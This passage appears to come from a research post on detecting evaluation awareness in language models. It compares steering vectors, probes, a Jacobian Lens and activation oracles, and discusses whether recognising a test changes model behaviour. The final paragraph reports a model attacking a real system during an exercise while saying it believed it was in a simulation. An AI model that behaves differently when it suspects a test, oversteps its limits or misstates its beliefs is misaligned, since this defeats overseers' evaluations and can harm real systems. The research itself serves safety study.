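| Harmful requests (HarmBench) | 5.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Real users' conversations (WildChat) | 14.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

Steering nearly eliminated the marker where it was already rare but hardly affected it on general knowledge questions, where the model almost always recognised a test. A developer who tried the vector only on harmful requests would have thought it worked almost perfectly. But the marker is still part of the output, so steering could in principle suppress it without removing the recognition, just as it could suppress explicit mentions of being tested.

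The main experiment tested whether three kinds of tool could predict the marker from activations recorded before it appeared. The first was a set of ten linear probes. The second was the Jacobian Lens, which resembles the logit lens but approximates the effect of the remaining layers with an average matrix. The researchers used it to measure how strongly an activation pointed towards words about evaluation. The third was an activation oracle, and they asked it whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They built all three on the original Qwen model, so none could have learned what the marker meant.

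The best version of each tool, reading the activation just before the model began to reason, had these AUROC scores:

| Questions | Probe | Jacobian Lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| BBH | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Triggers | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Median | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

EvalAwareBench and Triggers are sets of prompts for studying evaluation awareness. No tool did better than chance on Triggers. The scores on BBH mean little, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the marker with an AUROC of 0.97. Picking the best of many versions also inflates the results. The oracle's median of 0.63 was the highest of 18 versions, and the same search without the oracle's special training produced a best median of 0.58.

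Probes built from contrasting prompts, as many of Anthropic's steering vectors are, had medians of only 0.45–0.56. One of them was the direction used for steering in the table above. Like some other directions, it could change how often the marker appeared but couldn't predict when it would appear.

These failures don't prove that the tools would fail on Claude. The further training may have changed how the model represents evaluation, which would put tools built on the original model at a disadvantage. The marker also tended to appear on prompts that the original model had called test questions (rank correlation 0.42), but not on those where it had suspected that someone was checking its intentions (−0.09). On a set of agentic misalignment scenarios, similar to the ones Anthropic uses, the marker appeared in only 0.4% of answers even when the prompt announced an evaluation. The benchmark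 therefore mainly measures recognition of exam questions rather than honeypots. Still, exam questions contain obvious clues, so if a tool can't reliably detect recognition on them, there is little reason to trust it on subtler tests.

### Recognising a test without acting on it

Even a perfect measure of recognition wouldn't show how a model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. Suppose a model recognises every honeypot and never misbehaves, and a vector removes the recognition from a share s of conversations without any other effect. If the model misbehaves at a rate b when it doesn't recognise the test, then

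misbehaviour after steering = s × b

A result of 4% could mean that steering worked in 80% of conversations and b, the difference that recognising a test makes to the model's behaviour, is 5%, or that steering worked in 10% of conversations and b is 40%. A result of zero could mean that steering never worked, or that recognising a test makes no difference to this model's behaviour.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that recognising a test often makes little difference to how a model behaves. Amelie Knecht and co-authors added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on the answers. In the audits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw no obvious difference in behaviour scores between the scenarios that produced the most unspoken awareness of being tested and the rest. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal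 activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

By contrast, Santiago Aranguri and Joseph Bloom found that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. Katharina Deckenbach and co-authors found that training a model on how evaluations work can make it score as safer even if it never mentions a test. Changling Li and co-authors therefore measure separately how easy a test is to recognise and how readily a model acts on that recognition.

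A model's statements about its situation can also conflict with its actions. In September 2026, Anthropic described an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real system during a cybersecurity exercise. The model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although it had clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing this. When the researchers edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. The researchers couldn't determine from these edits what the model had originally believed, but they found that stronger evidence of a real setting wasn't enough to stop it.
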